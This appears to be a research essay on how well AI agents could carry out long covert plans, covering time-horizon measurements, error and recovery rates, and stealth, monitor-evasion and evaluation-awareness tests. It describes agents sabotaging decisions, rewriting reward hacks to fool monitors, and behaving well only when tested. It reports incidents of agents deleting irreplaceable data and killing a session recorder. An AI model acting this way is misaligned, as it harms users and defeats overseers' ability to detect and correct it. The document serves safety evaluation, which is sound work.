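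For forecasting, it matters more whether the gap is growing. If agents' horizon on real work were always one thirty-third of their horizon on METR's tasks, it would lag by about five doublings, or 18 months at the November pace. METR's follow-up studies roughly support a constant ratio, since they found similar exponential growth in other fields, though at very different levels. But Naam found that the horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly than projected between June and October 2026, and by Faisal's account the gap roughly tripled. If the gap kept growing like that, adding a fixed delay would not correct the forecast. A few months of data from one company can't settle this, but Naam's finding makes it risky to assume a constant delay.

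The gap matters for deliberate harm because an agent gets very poor feedback on whether its actions have stayed hidden. If it inserts a flaw into its developer's code and hears nothing, it can't easily tell whether its supervisors missed the flaw or are quietly investigating. An agent trying to break into a computer, by contrast, usually learns within seconds whether an attempt worked. Weak judgment therefore hinders a long secret operation more than it hinders the technical steps within it. This fits METR's finding, earlier in 2026, that agents were much better at software projects with checkable results than at stealth or strategy.

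### Disputes over the numbers

Estimates of the best agents' time horizons are very imprecise. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the best agents succeeded at most of the tasks. To find the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the agent fails. When there are few, a handful of results on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot. In May 2026, when METR added a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

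METR responded with the longer tasks in the November update, but timing people on a large set of such tasks is very expensive, because four attempts at a single 40-hour task take about a month of a skilled person's working time. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the claim that agents can do a week's work depends heavily on people's guesses about how long the work would take.

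Even the measured times are uncertain. METR averages only the successful attempts, so a task that defeats most people can look short if one person does it quickly. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that counting people's failed attempts lengthened the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR suspects that its times are instead too long, because its contractors know less about the task than someone who does similar work every day, and so probably take longer.

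The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. This makes sense because an error that makes every task look twice as long also doubles every horizon, so the growth rate stays the same. The blogger couldn't test whether METR gave its harder tasks to better people. If it did, the long tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, so the newest agents' horizons would be too low and the true growth would be faster than METR reports.

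Another criticism is that METR's formula assumes difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. METR originally fitted a separate slope β for each model. In March 2026 its researcher Alexander Barry tried one slope for all models, which better predicted results not used in the fit. Nguyen and Fithian kept the shared slope but dropped the linear assumption. They treated tasks like questions in a standardized exam, inferred each task's difficulty from which models solve it, and fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Their version beat Barry's on all twelve measures of predictive accuracy they calculated.

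The curve is close to a straight line except between about two and thirty minutes, where it is nearly flat, so a task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. An agent whose horizon rises from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon rises from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases look the same on METR's chart.

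This mainly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, with horizons between two and fifteen minutes. For the strongest models, the different methods nearly agree. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated a general ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, the scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart seems to track ability on software tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the curve should stay straight for tasks longer than those METR has used. If there is another flat stretch between a week and a month, agents could pass through it very quickly without becoming much more able.

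The flat stretch is an example of a general problem with benchmarks. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another, but the same increase in score may reflect a large gain in ability at one point on the scale and a small gain at another. Measuring tasks in hours doesn't remove this problem. Hours are real units, but of human time, and going from one-hour tasks to two-hour tasks may not take the same improvement as going from one week to two. On this view, the chart cannot show whether AI ability is growing faster, because ability has no natural unit.

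The objection is sound, but it matters less for predictions about particular tasks. To predict when agents will finish month-long software projects, a forecaster has to assume that the horizon, measured in hours, will keep growing regularly, but not that each doubling is an equal gain in ability. Without that second assumption, the forecaster's only reason to expect regular growth to continue is that it has continued since 2019.

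### What the tasks show about planning

A longer horizon shows that agents have become better at carrying out plans, at least in software. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as one long task, because people could divide them up and work in parallel. It gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each repair exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. An agent that completes a week of such work has to break a goal into steps, keep track of what it has learned and recover from its own mistakes. An agent would need the same skills to keep a hidden copy of itself running.

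METR's tasks leave out much of what makes an unwanted plan difficult. Nobody is trying to stop the agent. A bug doesn't react to being searched for, but a security team that notices an intruder can change passwords, set traps and examine old records. The agent also has no reason to hide, so it can write out its reasoning freely, try something conspicuous and start again. Early mistakes only slow it down, as long as its final answer is correct. Measuring how much an agent can do without readable reasoning requires a separate test.

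METR's tasks also have unusually clear goals, with instructions that describe the finished job and a program that can check for it. An agent trying, for example, to keep its influence over future models would have to decide for itself what to do next, whether it was making progress and when to stop, and would have to keep doing this with no natural end. Even designing an evaluation is much simpler, because the agent has a specific request and a known audience.

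The time a task takes a person may not be a good measure of how difficult such plans are for an agent. Nguyen and Fithian note that it predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks, but that other researchers found only a weak relationship in tests of video understanding and in a broad range of paid work, including office work. Nobody has shown that it predicts success at deceiving a supervisor, and an agent may find it harder to sustain a lie that a person could think of in ten seconds than to write a program that would take a person ten hours.

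The horizon is therefore more useful for ruling harms out than for showing that agents can cause them. When the best agents failed at most software tasks longer than a few minutes, it was reasonable to conclude that they couldn't run a technical operation lasting weeks, with or without supervision. Once agents can finish a week of technical work, the horizon no longer rules out operations of about that length. Any remaining reassurance has to come from limits on their reliability and their ability to hide, and from the people watching them.

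## How reliable must an agent be to carry out a long plan?

An agent that finishes half of its week-long tasks is useful to a company, because employees can check the results and discard the failures. A long secret plan would be reckless at the same success rate. The reliability an agent would need for such a plan depends on how quickly errors build up over a long task and on what happens when the agent fails.

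### How errors build up

Suppose that a plan has n steps, that each step succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, and that a single failure ruins the plan. The whole plan then succeeds with probability

p^n

An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps (0.99^100) and less than a 1% chance of completing 500. If it gets 99.9% right, it has a 90% chance of completing 100 steps and a 61% chance of completing 500.

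By the same formula, an agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with a success rate of s. For a 50% success rate, this is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this result to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. The improvement of 0.9 percentage points looks trivial on a short test, but it makes the achievable task ten times as long.

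The researchers also tested models on a long but very easy job that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words with a number beside each, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns fewer than half of its runs were still free of mistakes. The errors weren't independent, because models made more mistakes when the conversation already contained wrong answers, including ones the researchers had planted. Models that reason before answering largely avoided this effect.

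So p^n overestimates the chance of success for a model whose mistakes make further mistakes more likely, but underestimates it for an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes. The underestimate arises because the formula assumes that any error makes the plan fail.

### From a 50% horizon to a 99% horizon

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies the same idea to METR's data, with the time a person needs for the task in place of the number of steps. The hazard rate is the chance of a fatal error per unit of task length, given no such error so far. If it is constant, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability

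S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The horizon then works like a half-life, so doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

The 99% horizon is the value of t at which 2^(−t/h) equals 0.99. This is h × log₂(1/0.99), or about h/69. If an agent's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, its 99% horizon is about 35 minutes.

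Ord found that this curve, which has one adjustable number per agent, fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own formula, which has two. It fitted people's results less well. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them about a 6% chance at 12 hours, but they still succeeded more than 20% of the time. One possible reason is that people are better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes.

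Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned the constant hazard in February 2026. A new analysis had fitted METR's data with the Weibull distribution, which engineers use to describe how machines wear out:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

Here s sets the overall scale and k describes how the hazard changes during a task. The hazard is constant when k is 1, rises when k is above 1 and falls when k is below 1. Every agent had a k below 1, typically about 0.6, while people had a k of about 0.37. Newer agents had a lower hazard throughout, but nearly the same k as older ones.

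The 99% horizon follows in two steps. At the 50% horizon, (h/s)^k must equal ln 2, and at the 99% horizon, (t/s)^k must equal −ln 0.99. Dividing one by the other removes s and leaves (t/h)^k = 0.0145, so

t = h × 0.0145^(1/k)

With a k of 0.7 this is about h/420, roughly a sixth of what a constant hazard gives. Compared with an agent that has a constant hazard and the same h, an agent with a falling hazard is more reliable on tasks longer than h but less reliable on shorter ones. Both fail equally often on tasks of length h, so the agent whose hazard falls must have more of its failures early. The table shows the results for a 50% horizon of 40 hours.

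| Assumption | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | Chance of finishing a 160-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard (k = 1) | 13 hours | 6 hours | 35 minutes | 6% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.7 | 8 hours | 2.7 hours | 6 minutes | 16% |
| Falling hazard, k = 0.6 | 6 hours | 1.7 hours | 2 minutes | 20% |

The 99% figures are extrapolations, and they can be absurd. With a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of an hour and a half, a person's 99% horizon would be less than a tenth of a second. METR's own formula fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, and Ord notes that it gives agents a 99% horizon about 20 times as long. There isn't enough data to tell which is right. Even if all 228 of METR's tasks were the same length, an agent with 99% reliability would fail only about two of them, far too few to show the shape of the curve.

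*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's rating, so that success depends on how the agent's ability compares with it. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of h completes a task of length t with probability h/(h + t), which puts its 99% horizon at h/99. This model fits the data about as well as one that treats a task as a chain of steps. But if agents fail at long tasks because those tasks are harder, and not because they have more steps, then an agent might manage a secret, months-long plan made up entirely of easy steps much better than its horizon suggests.

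### Does the hazard really fall during a task?

METR's chart compares tasks of different lengths rather than following one task from beginning to end. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) mainly objects that such a comparison can't distinguish a hazard that falls during a task from differences between tasks.

A made-up case shows why. Half of all tasks, at every length, are hard for an agent and have a half-life of one hour. The other half are easy and have a half-life of 16 hours. The hazard is constant within each task. Overall, the agent fails 27% of one-hour tasks, but its success rate falls only from 45% on four-hour tasks to 36% on eight-hour tasks, which looks like a hazard of about 6% per hour. The hazard seems to fall only because nearly all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao proves that a fitted k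 is only a lower limit, so a curve with a k of 0.6 is equally consistent with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises during each task.

Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as a task goes on. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed exactly as often as a single run of a two-hour task, however much the tasks differ in difficulty. If the hazard falls, the single task with the same success rate is longer than two hours, and if the hazard rises, it is shorter. Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs and found no evidence of a falling hazard. For several of the strongest models, the test suggested a rising hazard, but in METR's newer data that result disappeared among tasks with measured human completion times.

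The test also assumes that runs of the same task are independent, that the mix of hard and easy tasks is the same at every length, and that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao checked the last assumption with chains of simple sums. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B got the first 24 sums right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same sums began a chain of 48. The effect was stronger in a second model, from OpenAI. The biggest cause seemed to be the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

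These were small models doing arithmetic, so the result may not carry over to agents. But it means that a record of which tasks an agent finished can't show where in a task it fails. To find that out, evaluators would have to check at fixed points whether each run was still on track.

Which explanation is right matters for a secret plan. If an agent fails mostly at particular kinds of task, and knows which they are, it could become much more reliable by planning around them. If its failures are spread evenly across everything it does, choosing a different plan won't help.

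### When failure is free and when it isn't

The success rate that a plan requires depends on how much the agent would lose by failing. Suppose the agent gains G if it succeeds, and is exposed and loses L if it fails. An attempt is then worthwhile only if the probability of success is greater than L/(G + L). Any chance of success is enough for an agent that would lose nothing, but an agent that would lose 99 times as much as it could gain needs a chance of more than 99%. The loss could easily be that large for an agent with distant goals, because its developer might respond by withdrawing or modifying the model, which would end all of its later opportunities. This threshold applies to an agent that judges its chances well, and a reckless agent might try anyway and occasionally succeed.

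Where nobody notices the failures, or where they do no harm to the plan, the agent can keep trying. If its attempts are independent, m tries include at least one success with probability

1 − (1 − p)^m

| Chance of success per attempt | The first attempt must work | Up to 10 free attempts | Free attempts needed for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 459 |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | 44 |
| 50% | 50% | 99.9% | 7 |
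| 90% | 90% | Almost 100% | 2 |

Being able to retry without consequences makes an even bigger difference to a long plan. An agent that succeeds half the time at each of 20 steps would complete the sequence about once in a million attempts. If it could try each step up to ten times, it would complete the sequence 98% of the time. Without retries, it would need to succeed at each step 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of finishing.

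This is why an unreliable agent can break into a computer more easily than it can cover up the break-in. It can try hundreds of commands if the computer is poorly monitored, but once a security team stops believing the agent, it can't fix the problem by lying again.

Agents gain less from retrying than the formula suggests, because their attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated runs of the same task usually have the same outcome. Suppose an agent succeeds in half of its runs on a set of tasks, but on a third of the tasks every run fails. The formula would give it a 99% chance of success within seven tries, but it could not complete more than two-thirds of the tasks however often it tried.

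An agent could also make several private drafts and act only on the best one. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested an ordinary version of this in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, training a small model called Scout to judge an agent's runs and select one. On Terminal-Bench, a set of jobs that agents do by typing commands, selecting from five runs per task raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2%. On BixBench, which tests the analysis of biological data, the rate rose only from 50.1% to 53.2%, even with 16 runs per task. If the runs had been independent and Scout had always chosen correctly, both rates would have been close to 100%.

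### Noticing and repairing mistakes

Retrying also requires the agent to know that it has failed. In the simple model of a long plan, repairing half of all errors has the same effect as making half as many, so it doubles the number of steps an agent can complete. Repairing nine out of ten errors multiplies that number by ten. In principle, an error-prone agent could carry out a very long plan if it were good at noticing and repairing its errors.

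The agents that researchers studied in 2026 usually failed to recover from their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 runs of programming, computer use and scientific analysis. After the first mistake, the agent solved the task 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of these runs it never noticed the mistake. At that rate of recovery, an agent could complete about 1.4 times as many steps as one that never recovers.

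A similar figure comes from *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), led by a different Zhao, which examined 1,794 Terminal-Bench runs by seven models, most of them from 2025. In 71% of the successful runs, the agent had recovered from at least one error. But almost twice as many runs failed as succeeded, so if every failed run contained an error, agents recovered in about 27% of the runs with errors.

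Mistakes that ruin a run tend to happen early and stay hidden. The failed runs were typically 27 steps long, and Zhao and colleagues placed the decisive error at about step seven. The agent typically had only one more step to recover, and the first visible sign of trouble appeared about ten steps after the error. In one run, GPT-5 tried to move into a project's folder. The command failed without an error message, and the agent continued as if it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong place, and the mistake became apparent only when it tried to save the work at step 23.

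In more than half of the decisive errors, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. Only a third came from a lack of knowledge or skill. Successful and failed runs produced error signals about equally often, but agents responded to at least one of these signals in 92% of the successful runs and 37% of the failed ones.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports much the same for teams of agents, based on 95 failed runs. The original fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the mistaken belief before the end, but in most of those runs no agent acted on the contradiction. When agents did change course, they never fully removed the original fault. An AI model made these judgments without a human check, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the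 findings agree with those of studies that people annotated.

Wang and colleagues discuss an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner," sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply.

How well agents recover from mistakes depends heavily on feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that programming agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time, because failing tests and error messages exposed the problem. On computer-use tasks, agents usually noticed that something was wrong but solved only 19%, because nothing confirmed whether a repair had worked. When a mistake didn't trigger an error message, agents caught it in only about one run in seven.

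An agent carrying out a secret plan works in the second kind of surroundings, or worse. If it wrongly assumes a log is switched off, it gets no error message. It might continue on that assumption for hundreds of steps, as the website builder did for twenty, leaving more evidence against itself with each one. Judging by the models of early 2026, agents also can't yet make up for this by reviewing their own work. Rahman and colleagues gave six leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the complete records of other agents' runs. Even the best found the first mistake in less than a third of the programming and computer-use runs.

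But recovery may be fairly easy to improve. After training on about 1,900 labeled runs, the 4-billion-parameter Scout, which is tiny by current standards, located mistakes better than all six, and it did so on scientific tasks unlike any it had trained on. Customers want agents that catch their own errors, so developers have good reason to train them to do it. As agents get better at this, their unreliability will provide less protection.

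### The same errors cause accidents

The mistakes that would ruin a secret plan also cause harm in ordinary work. Rahman and colleagues checked all their runs for unsafe actions, including successful ones, and found 65. None was needed for the task, three-quarters were irreversible, and in nearly every case the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

In one run, an agent building a software project ran out of disk space, so it deleted the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of the results from an experiment that had been running for weeks. The agent then finished the project and passed the test. Like the website builder, it had mistakenly acted on a belief it hadn't checked.

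In another run, an agent killed the process that was recording its session. Many of the unsafe actions came late in long runs, when agents were clearing files or freeing resources so that they could continue. Unreliable agents can therefore cause accidents that someone who saw only the result could easily mistake for deliberate misbehavior, such as an attempt to escape monitoring.

Greater reliability reduces accidents but makes long plans more feasible, and the second effect can be much larger. Suppose an agent's rate of fatal errors falls from one step in 100 to one in 1,000. For the same amount of work, it probably causes about a tenth as many accidents. But its chance of completing a 500-step plan without a fatal error rises from 0.7% to 61%, about ninety times as high.

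## Can agents recognise their situation and conceal what they do?

An agent could get every technical step of a secret plan right and still fail because it didn't notice someone was reviewing its work, or because it wrote the plan down where a monitor could read it. Google DeepMind has tested several companies' models for these weaknesses, but only models from 2025 or earlier. Anthropic's tests are more recent and cover its own models.

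### Google DeepMind's sixteen tests

Phuong and colleagues built five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. They ran them on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Pro and Deep Think (a version that reasons for longer), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and DeepSeek R1. The instructions explicitly told the models to be stealthy or break rules, so the results measure the models' ability to do these things rather than their tendency to do them.

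In each stealth test, the agent has an official job, a secret side task and some form of oversight to get past. The automated monitors can't read the agent's chain of thought, because the researchers wanted their conclusion to hold even for a developer that doesn't check that reasoning.

| Stealth test | Official job and secret task | Best model | People | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
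| Cover your tracks | Make to-do lists from a user's email, but cause the user to miss a meeting and leave no evidence | 65 out of 100 (Deep Think) | 76 out of 100 | None |
| Decision sabotage | Help a person choose between job applicants, but steer them to the weaker one unnoticed | 45% success (Flash) | 32% | Flash, Pro |
| Strategic rule breaking | Answer support tickets under rules that slow the work down and that another system spot-checks | 49% of the maximum score (Deep Think) | Close to the best models | Deep Think |
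| Classifier evasion | Send emails that contain secret information past an imperfect monitor that reads them all | 16% success (Pro) | 56% | None |
| Oversight pattern | Do the same with a monitor that never errs but reads only some emails | 35% success (Pro) | Close to the best models | Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |

Phuong and colleagues report an overall result of two passes in five tests. That is the score of the best single model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but three of the five tests were passed by at least one model.

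The researchers concluded that models could manage simple sabotage but struggled with strategy and long-term planning. However, Deep Think did better on the "cover your tracks" test, where every other model scored below 20, so longer reasoning may help a great deal in open-ended situations of this kind. The improvement wasn't general, because Deep Think never succeeded at the "oversight pattern" test.

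In the hiring test, people chose the better applicant 97% of the time when they had no assistant or an honest one. They chose the weaker applicant in 56% of trials when Flash was sabotaging them, 46% with Pro and 35% with a human saboteur, although the differences between the models and the humans were not statistically significant. The models' strategies were unsophisticated, and they still made blatant mistakes. Part of their advantage was speed. When the researchers delayed Pro's replies, its rate of successful, unsuspected sabotage fell by eight percentage points, apparently because people rely less on a slow assistant. So an agent may not need much skill to mislead a supervisor who is in a hurry.

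In the situational awareness tests, the agent worked on a simulated Linux computer where it could edit its own settings. It could reach its goal only by noticing and removing a constraint that nobody had mentioned. A model passed a test if it succeeded more than 20% of the time.

The best model, Deep Think, passed three of the eleven tests. In these, the agent had to re-enable a disabled tool, find one of its own earlier answers in its logs, or gain permission to write to a file. The best success rates were 70%, 73% and 90%. No model scored above 15% on any other test. Deep Think scored 15% on a test in which a person had to approve the agent's actions every few steps, and the agent had to change that interval. No model solved the four tests that involved a faulty tool, a slow tool, a limit on tool calls, or the amount of text the model could take in.

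The models usually failed because they didn't notice the constraint or didn't try changing their settings. They succeeded far more often when told about the relevant settings. The low scores are therefore less reassuring than they look, because an agent that maintains its developer's software may well read about its own settings while working.

### How stealthy is stealthy enough?

Phuong and colleagues argue that to cause severe harm, a schemer would need "top human-level stealth", which they define as the 95th percentile of human ability. They reason that ordinary oversight, such as code review and security monitoring, has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging or taking over their companies. If oversight of AI agents is at least as strong, an agent would need to be as skilled as those few people.

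The researchers had too few people to estimate the 95th percentile, only five in two of the tests, so they used a lower bar. To pass most stealth tests, a model had to do better than the average of the top half of the people, which is near the 79th percentile in a bell-shaped distribution. A lower bar is cautious, since a model can pass without being as stealthy as the argument requires. But the people in the rule-breaking test did unexpectedly badly, and the researchers suspect that some of them didn't take such a long and complicated task very seriously. The pass marks are therefore very noisy.

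Phuong and colleagues treat a model as incapable of severe harm through scheming unless it passes at least four of the five stealth tests and at least nine of the eleven situational awareness tests. None of the models came close to passing nine situational awareness tests. The comparison with employees is the weaker part of the argument, and the researchers partly concede this when they say that differences between AI and people could put the threshold in the wrong place. The hiring test already shows one such difference, since a model can reply faster than any human saboteur.

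When Phuong and colleagues published these results in conference proceedings in July 2026, every model they had tested was at least several months out of date. They expected situational awareness to improve soon.

### Hidden tasks and kept secrets

In April 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview for opaque reasoning, secret keeping and careful action, the three abilities it considered necessary for causing harm undetected. Its main test of secret keeping was SHADE-Arena, which pairs a legitimate task with a harmful side task and instructs the model to complete both without arousing suspicion. In runs with long chains of thought, Mythos Preview succeeded about 3.8% of the time, compared with about 0% for earlier models. *Covert Capabilities*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card, reports success rates under realistic reasoning settings of 4% to 5% for Mythos Preview, 0% to 3% for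 Claude Opus 4.6 and less than 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The change is small but important, because it means a model can sometimes reason at length during a hidden task without revealing it. The rate is still far too low for a long operation. If an agent had an independent 3.8% chance of success on each of three such tasks, it would complete all three about once in 18,000 attempts. On a second, private test that Anthropic considers closer to its employees' real use, Mythos Preview did slightly better or slightly worse than Opus, depending on the setting.

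Anthropic also gave models a password, told them never to reveal it, and had another AI try to extract it over a long conversation. None of the recent models reliably kept the secret. Opus 4.6 did best. Mythos Preview did about as badly as the older Opus 4.5, mainly because both were more easily fooled when the questioner wrote the opening words of their replies.

Anthropic had no purpose-built test for careful action, so it repeated the side-task tests but told the model to attempt only what it was confident of doing undetected. With the most effective instructions, Mythos Preview attempted a single SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. This could mean that it had correctly identified its best opportunity, although one task is too little evidence to tell. But the same instructions lowered its success rate on the private test, so Anthropic suspects that the 35% was either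 a coincidence or a sign that opportunities are unusually easy to judge in SHADE-Arena.

Copies of a model that can't communicate may each need to act only rarely, so Anthropic also tested whether models could perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 could do so when the testers supplied an obvious source of randomness. Mythos Preview acted too rarely, because it tended to second-guess itself when its method indicated that it should act. In more realistic conditions without such help, all the models almost never acted. The models were also allowed to reason openly about the choice, which a model with something to hide could not safely do.

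Concealment was much easier with feedback. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview records of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in its training task to get a good score, and asked it to rewrite them so that a monitor would be less likely to flag them. It lowered the detection rates with one attempt at each record, but never enough to escape a "severe" rating. When it could make up to 50 attempts and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the reward hacks dropped below that threshold. Anthropic later clarified that this tested only one key component of its monitoring. An agent wouldn't normally see a monitor's reasoning, and this result gives developers a good reason to keep it hidden.

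### Why written reasoning matters

Opaque reasoning, the remaining ability on Anthropic's list, determines how much of a plan has to appear in the chain of thought. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens. To choose each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, one after another. This limits how many steps of reasoning can build on each other before the model has to write something. To take more steps, it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back.

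A model can answer an easy question, or decide not to mention something, in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. But if a plan takes hundreds of steps that each depend on the last, much of the reasoning has to go through text that people or other AI models can read. A hard plan therefore leaves traces, even if the model would otherwise conceal it.

This is why Anthropic can find Mythos Preview's reasoning useful without trusting it as a full account of the model's motives. If the model leaves something that influenced it out of its reasoning, it probably can't also reason about that influence at length.

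Anthropic has some evidence that Mythos Preview relies on reasoning it writes out in readable text. The model does better at software tasks when it has more time to reason, and its time horizon on mathematics problems is "much higher" with a chain of thought than without one. It did just as well on mathematics problems when testers paraphrased its reasoning, so it wasn't storing information in wording that only it could understand. Meaningless filler text in place of reasoning, such as a list of numbers, also helped it a little. Anthropic thinks models use the extra processing to run several small computations in parallel, which is much less useful for planning than steps that build on one another.

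The gap between the two horizons matters, and so does whether it is growing. Suppose an agent can finish 40-hour tasks with written reasoning and five-minute tasks without it. Over the next year, the longer horizon grows tenfold, the rate in METR's November update, while the shorter one only doubles. The horizons are then 400 hours and ten minutes, and the ratio between them has risen from 480 to 2,400. In this made-up case, the agent depends on written reasoning for a growing share of what it can do, so anyone who reads that reasoning can still see its most ambitious plans.

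But the shorter horizon has doubled too. An agent that can do the equivalent of ten minutes of human thinking without writing anything down may be able to judge privately whether a situation looks like a test, or whether a small error would pass as an honest mistake. Monitoring written reasoning is therefore a better safeguard against long, adaptive plans than against subtle underperformance. However, horizons on mathematics problems may be a poor guide to how well a model can deceive people without writing out its reasoning.

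Developers could lose this safeguard through the way they train models. If training rewards a model for reasoning that looks good, the model may learn to leave out incriminating parts without behaving any better. Anthropic tries to avoid this, but a technical error gave the scoring code access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes. The company doesn't know how much this affected the model's reasoning. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

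New model designs are another threat, because some would let a model do much more step-by-step reasoning without writing readable text. *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, uses a concept from Google DeepMind to propose a way of estimating how much of this hidden reasoning a given design allows. Redwood wants AI companies to disclose this kind of information about their models, which would give outsiders some warning before chains of thought became much less informative.

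### The models that followed

Anthropic has released several more capable models since April 2026. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, focused on Claude Mythos 5 and a model it called Model 2. Anthropic still judged its models unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but the first limitation it listed was that those capabilities might be stronger than it believed. It also warned that the capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

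This judgment matters because, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, if models are unlikely to be able to misbehave in secret, the absence of visible misbehavior is evidence that they aren't misbehaving. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assesses Anthropic's case, but relies only on the company's report.

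A month later, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and carrying out covert side tasks. Anthropic's monitoring found no sandbagging. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low," because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

Mythos 5.2 followed in November. METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The model's system card, which the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, has separate sections on evasive abilities and on control of the chain of thought.

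These later assessments suggest that the rates from April understate what the best models of late 2026 can do. General ability is an unreliable guide to by how much, so finding out how well a new model can hide something requires testing that directly. Mythos Preview, for example, was far more capable than Opus 4.6 at software and cybersecurity but worse at keeping a password and at acting at a chosen rate.

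### Telling a test from real use

A weakness of all these tests is that the model may detect that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Sometimes the model writes in its chain of thought or answer that it might be in a test, and researchers can count how often this happens. When it doesn't, they have to look for signs of evaluation awareness in its internal activity.

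cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic did this for Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity examined records from an automated audit of its behavior. A judge model then scored each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a specific choice.

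| Model | Audit records scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Mythos 5.2 may have recognized more than 43% of the tests, because the score leaves out cases where its suspicion of a test made no apparent difference. The percentages also depend on how well the judge interprets internal signals, which are much harder to check than a written statement.

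Recognizing a test would do no harm if models behaved the same way regardless, and Anthropic asks for this in its written principles for Claude. But a model with an unwanted goal would have good reason to behave well only in tests. Suppose it would misbehave once in every 1,000 real situations. If it can't tell tests from real use, 2,000 tests will miss the problem about 14% of the time. If it recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in those, 2,000 tests will miss it about 82% of the time. Running more tests helps only if some are realistic enough that the model mistakes them for real use.

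Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring its own staff's real use of Mythos Preview, where there is no test for the model to recognise. This is the strongest check available, but ordinary work rarely produces the extreme situations in which a hidden goal might matter most. Anthropic therefore also repeated its audits while suppressing the internal patterns associated with suspecting a test. This made the model modestly more willing to cooperate with misuse and harmful instructions, but had a limited effect on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

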